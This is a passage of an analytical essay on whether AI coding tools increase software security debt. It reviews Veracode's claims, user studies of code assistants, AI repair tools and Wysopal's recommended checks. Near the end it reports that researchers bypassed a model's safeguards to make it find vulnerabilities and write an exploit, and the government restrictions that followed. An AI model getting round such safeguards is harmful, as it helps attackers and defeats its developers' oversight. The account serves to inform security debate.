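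The true number is certainly higher, because the method can't detect AI code without a signature and doesn't cover closed-source software or vulnerabilities without a public fix. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated that the real number was five to ten times what they detect. He based this on projects such as OpenClaw, which has more than 300 advisories and appears to be heavily vibe-coded. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there. OpenClaw is a single, unusual project, so it is a weak basis for an estimate about all software.

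OpenClaw may also distort the trend, since it accounts for half of the ten recent vulnerabilities shown on the project's page. And AI tools were writing more of the world's code over the same months. Demirer and colleagues found Claude Code's signature alone on more than 5% of public GitHub commits by early 2026, up from none about a year earlier. So the count could rise steeply without AI code getting any worse.

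The Georgia Tech project shows that flaws from AI tools reach software that people publish and use, which tests on short programming tasks cannot show. But it can trace only vulnerabilities that someone has fixed, so it offers no direct evidence that these flaws are accumulating as security debt.

### AI that finds and repairs old flaws

AI could also shrink the backlog. Anthropic's Claude Code Security, released as a preview in February 2026, follows data through a program to look for flaws that pattern-matching scanners miss. According to CSIS, it checks its own findings for false alarms and suggests fixes that a person has to approve. The tool can't easily determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the running system, because that often depends on settings and other software outside the code.

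According to Veracode, Wysopal accepts that AI is exposing years of old flaws within months. When AI finds a flaw that has been in a program since 2015, the known backlog grows by one, although the program is no less secure than it was before. If nobody fixes the flaw for a year, it becomes security debt by Veracode's definition, which covers only known vulnerabilities. Security debt could therefore rise sharply in 2027 because AI has written more flaws, because it has found more old ones, or both. Veracode's headline percentages would not distinguish between these causes.

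Finding old flaws makes software safer only if someone repairs them. A company that learns of 1,000 old flaws and can fix only 90 a month will still have 550 of them after five months. Attackers can use similar tools to look for the same flaws, and CSIS expects both sides to work faster without either gaining a decisive advantage.

Wysopal has wanted AI to do more of the repairs since at least 2024, when he told his Black Hat audience that ChatGPT was not reliable enough and that the work needed a specially trained model. Some signs suggest that AI is speeding up repairs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bug-fixing pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, and they did not count security fixes separately. Among Veracode's customers,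 the time to fix half of all flaws fell by only nine days in a year, but most of that year preceded the strongest tools of 2026.

Veracode advises organisations with a lot of debt to use AI repair tools to raise the share of flaws they fix each month from under 5% to over 10% within two quarters. It gives no evidence that its customers have reached this target. An improvement of that size would make a large difference to how quickly debt builds up, but developers' reluctance to accept automated fixes without reviewing them could slow progress.

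Flaws in third-party components are likely to be harder to fix. When AI finds a flaw in a popular open-source library, its maintainers can repair it once, but every company that uses the library still has to install the new version and check that nothing else breaks. Half of the flaws Veracode finds in third-party components are still open after 358 days, nearly four months longer than for flaws in general. Faster patches from maintainers would do little to shorten that time unless companies also installed them faster.

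## Developers' trust in AI-written code, and the checks Wysopal recommends

How much AI-written code a company checks depends partly on whether its developers think it needs checking. In 2024 Wysopal told TechTarget that developers would trust such code more, and added, "We need to trust AI less". He later argued that developers under deadline pressure accept code that works without fully understanding how it works. He also argued that they get less practice at spotting flaws over time because, as he wrote in his essay for Veracode, "the machine is doing the drafting and the human is doing the approving".

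A developer's "trust" in AI-written code can mean believing it is secure, not reading it, or being unable to judge it, and any of these can happen without the others. An expert in a hurry may skip code that she suspects is flawed. A beginner may read every line and have no idea whether it is secure. These problems need different remedies, because a warning about overconfidence doesn't give the expert more time or teach the beginner about security.

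A vibe coder never reads the code closely. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), when something breaks, a vibe coder gives the error message back to the AI instead of tracing the problem. The AI often writes the build and packaging settings too. A mistake in such settings caused a leak of Claude Code, although the application's own code was sound. People who can't program are unable to judge the result. But a vibe coder doesn't necessarily believe that the code is secure, and may not care about security in a weekend project.

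Studies differ on how careless vibe coders are. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informal sources, found that people often trusted the output uncritically, skipped testing or left the checking to the AI. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of videos of developers at work, found that all of them reviewed the code often, though lightly, and that most avoided trusting it too much. These developers generally had the expertise to recognise bad code, and they may have been more careful on camera. One viewer objected that "code review is not vibe coding", which is correct under the strict definition.

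### Experiments with early assistants

The study that best fits Wysopal's premise is an old one, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). Its 47 participants, mostly students, attempted five short programming tasks. An assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, was available to 33 of them, and the other 14 worked without it. On four of the five tasks, a smaller share of the people with the assistant wrote secure answers. For example, 3% of them wrote a secure answer to the task of signing a message cryptographically, compared with 21% of those without the assistant.

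People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it. Among those with the assistant, people who wrote insecure answers tended to trust it more. On a task about restricting access to files, they gave it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those who wrote secure answers.

These results are weaker than they look. Each person in the smaller group counts for seven percentage points. When the researchers combined the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant's effect on security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The paper also gives conflicting figures for SQL injection. In the text, 36% of people with the assistant wrote vulnerable code, against 7% of people without it, but the results table implies 21% for the second group. That would be three people instead of one, and the difference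 between the groups could then easily be due to chance.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a milder effect in *Lost at C*. They asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in C, where memory-handling mistakes often cause serious vulnerabilities. Students with a Codex assistant produced severe security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs came from code the students wrote themselves.

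The two studies may not conflict. Perry and colleagues also set one task in C, and it was the only task where the assistant made no clear difference to security. But both studies tested models far weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence about current tools.

### Experiments with newer assistants

Two experiments published in 2026 found no significant effect of AI assistance on security. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build part of a web application where users log in and manage a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. The researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, with one point for each type of flaw it avoided. The averages were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26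 with paid Gemini. These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that Gemini made the code less secure.

The scores by type of flaw resemble Veracode's test results, in that AI did best where a standard safe method exists. About 40% of developers without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those with it, and the rate of SQL injection flaws was 21% without AI and about 10% with it. The rates of cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery flaws hardly differed. In cross-site request forgery, another website tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, and about 95% of the programs were open to this attack with or without AI.

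More experienced programmers wrote somewhat more secure code, and several said they used their experience to check Gemini's answers. One participant trusted Gemini because they were "not knowledgeable enough" to know whether its code was insecure, and this inability to judge is what worries Wysopal. However, participants with no security background did no worse than the others, and their average score was highest with paid Gemini.

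Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) recruited 44 professional Java developers for *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The two tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program read a user's Gmail account through OAuth, which grants access without giving the program the user's password.

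None of the solutions was fully secure, with or without Copilot, although the researchers had told everyone they would assess security. Most developers still believed their solutions were secure. Developers recognised that their solution was insecure in eight of 44 cases without Copilot and three of 44 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the study is good evidence that developers are overconfident, but only weak evidence that AI makes them more overconfident.

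The OAuth task illustrates, on a small scale, Wysopal's argument that AI assistants add vulnerabilities by increasing the volume of code. With Copilot, 20 of 22 developers finished a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and they took 23 minutes on average instead of 62. None of these programs was fully secure, so Copilot doubled the number of working but insecure programs without making developers measurably more careless.

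Both experiments used models that are now old and asked participants to think about security, which an employer with a deadline may not do. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues watched professional engineers work with Gemini's command-line agent. None mentioned security in their first request, not even those who had just explained the relevant vulnerabilities in an interview. The researchers concluded that developers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it, and that review has to compete with time pressure.

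That supports the first part of Wysopal's premise, but the study included only 15 people and had no comparison group. It doesn't show that developers are losing their skills, because the researchers saw each person only once. Testing that claim would require following the same developers for years. They might lose the habit of anticipating flaws, or they might become better reviewers because they review so much more.

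### What developers say they do

In a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly. Only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. SRLabs, a security consultancy, cites both figures in its post *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*.

The 96% would include anyone who trusts the code almost completely, and the question was about whether the code works, not whether it is secure. The 52% who don't always check may still check most of the time. Even so, at least 48% of the developers must both lack full trust in AI code and sometimes commit it unchecked. Overconfidence is probably not the whole explanation for them. They may be short of time, or may expect a colleague or a test to catch any problem.

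People's stated views of AI code may also be a poor guide to how they use it. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of 162 vibe coders, found that experience affected how they worked but not how they perceived vibe coding.

This weakens the claim that developers trust AI too much, but companies face the same risk from unchecked code whether the developer was confident or busy. It also suggests that Wysopal's 2024 advice to trust AI less would achieve little by itself. He seems to have reached a similar view. In his Veracode essay, he says that fifteen years ago he thought the main obstacle was developers' lack of awareness, but he now thinks training can't compete with incentives and time pressure.

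### The recommended checks

Most of Wysopal's recommendations would therefore work whatever developers believe about the code. The table combines his recommendations from his CyberScoop article and his Veracode essay.

| Recommendation | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| Treat AI-written code as untrusted and test it automatically before release | Models write flaws, and developers accept code that works |
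| Control which outside packages developers and AI tools can use | Models suggest outdated, vulnerable or nonexistent packages |
| Block code that fails the company's security policy | Deadlines tempt people to release it anyway |
| Propose and test a repair while the developer is still writing the code | Repair doesn't keep up with new flaws |
| Provide approved frameworks with secure defaults | Developers may not recognise an unsafe choice |
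| Record the tests, repairs, approvals and accepted risks | Companies can't show how they checked AI-written code |

Wysopal recommends keeping records mainly because a company may later have to prove that it had adequate controls. Keeping records doesn't make code safer, but if companies also recorded which code AI wrote, researchers could measure that code's effect on security debt. They can't do this now because AI-written code isn't reliably labeled.

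Automatic testing is less reliable than the table suggests. A scanner can detect a database query made by joining strings, but it can't determine which customers should be allowed to see which invoices. For code that handles identity, permissions or payments, SRLabs suggests writing down what must always be true, adding at least one test of something the program must refuse to do, and finding a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool. These extra rules address the gap directly, but they take up human time, which is already scarce.

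Blocking also requires accurate tools. Wysopal warns that developers who get more findings than they can fix become "numb", and that teams work around tools that slow them down. Developers could therefore start evading a strict policy if the scanner is noisy.

### Prompts, AI reviewers and safer defaults

A developer could also ask the AI to write secure code. Only two of the 44 developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues deliberately did anything like this. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but its first answer still contained all three flaws the researchers found in solutions to the connection task. When the developer asked it to double-check for security, it corrected one. The other developer asked for a security review, received useful advice and left the task without acting on it.

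The researchers then reopened 38 of the Copilot conversations themselves and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it "based on security best practices". On the connection task, Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases where the code could use an outdated encryption protocol, but it added a missing check that the server's certificate matched the server's name in only 42% of cases. On the OAuth task, it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the flaws, including a missing safeguard against intercepted login codes.

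A second request therefore takes almost no effort and can remove many simple flaws, and a coding tool could send it automatically. It is a basic form of AI review, and a better model, or a separate reviewer with access to the whole project, might catch more than GPT-4o did. But SRLabs reports from its own audits that almost all AI findings still need an expert to judge whether an attacker could reach the flaw and how much harm it would do. A team that treats a clean AI review as proof of security would be trusting the review too much.

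The connection task also gives some support to Wysopal's preference for secure defaults. Java's standard library checks by default that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate, and 41 of the 44 developers left that check in place. For this kind of connection, the library doesn't check the server's name unless the programmer enables that check, and none of the 44 did. The researchers weren't testing defaults, and developers may know one check better than the other. Even so, a safe default would probably have protected nearly everyone, with or without Copilot, while the follow-up request fixed fewer than half of the cases.

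Framework defaults don't include a company's own rules about who may see what, and they protect only the code that uses them. A company with many old applications would first have to move them to the approved framework, which is slow.

### Letting AI repair code

Wysopal wants AI to do much of the repair work, but he admits that developers resist this. In his CyberScoop article, he calls it counterintuitive that people who let AI write their code often won't let it fix that code without human review. Repairs can then go only as fast as people can review them, while AI keeps producing new flaws more quickly.

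Developers may have good reason to be cautious about AI-written repairs. A repair often changes a program that customers already depend on, so a bad one can break something that works, whereas new code has no users yet. This caution is also somewhat at odds with the premise that developers trust AI-written code, since the same developers can be quite suspicious of AI when a mistake would be serious and visible. A security flaw in a new feature may be just as serious, but nobody sees it at the time.

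Wysopal says companies should trust the tests rather than the model, which is how he reconciles automated repair with his warning against the trust it seems to require. In the Veracode essay, he sums up this approach as "agents generate, systems govern". He says an AI repair should draw on reliable security findings, follow the company's policy and come with evidence from real testing.

This works well for a flaw like the SQL injection in the earlier example. After the AI rewrites the query, one test can confirm that it still returns user 42's record, and another can send the malicious text and confirm that no records come back. Those tests are good evidence whether a person or an AI wrote the repair, and a person would add little by reading it. Rerunning the scanner alone would be weaker evidence, because it would show only that the scanner no longer detects the flaw.

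For the invoice page, someone first has to say which customers may see which invoices. If the same AI guesses the rule, writes the repair and then writes the test, all three can be wrong in the same way. Wysopal says only that companies must find "an acceptable balance between risk and speed". Companies could sensibly start by automating repairs that a test can check and keeping human review for flaws that depend on their own rules. This would free reviewers from routine work, but the overall gain in repair speed would depend on how many of a company's flaws are routine.

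### Access to advanced models

Wysopal does not want companies to ban AI coding tools and has opposed government restrictions on the most capable models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the US government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic suspended both models for every customer. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

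Two days later, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, published the Free Fable letter. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) names Wysopal among the first 40 or so signatories, and SC Media later counted 126. The signatories argued that finding insecure code is a basic part of writing secure code, and that other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could do what had alarmed the government. They said programmers needed AI to fix their new code and "decades of legacy code" before attackers found the flaws.

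Signing the letter was consistent with the rest of Wysopal's argument. If AI repair is the main way to keep up with AI-written flaws, taking away the best models makes it harder for companies to fix them. But if other models could do the same things, as the letter claims, the restriction did little to stop attackers, and defenders also lost less than the letter suggests. SC Media quotes one critic, Zack Korman of the AI security company Embroidery, as saying that the letter's statements "contradict each other". He also pointed out that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even without the order, because Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations.

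The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day with a new filter. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, so developers still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

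Four weeks later, in the announcement of Veracode's July test results, Wysopal said he stood by his position and called for "transparent, evidence-based safety" instead of restricted access. He also told companies to scan AI-written code, fix it and "never ship it blind". The two positions are compatible because he would restrict the code a company releases, not the model that wrote it. But checks on released code protect only the companies that use them, and don't stop an attacker from using the same model to find flaws in everyone else's software.
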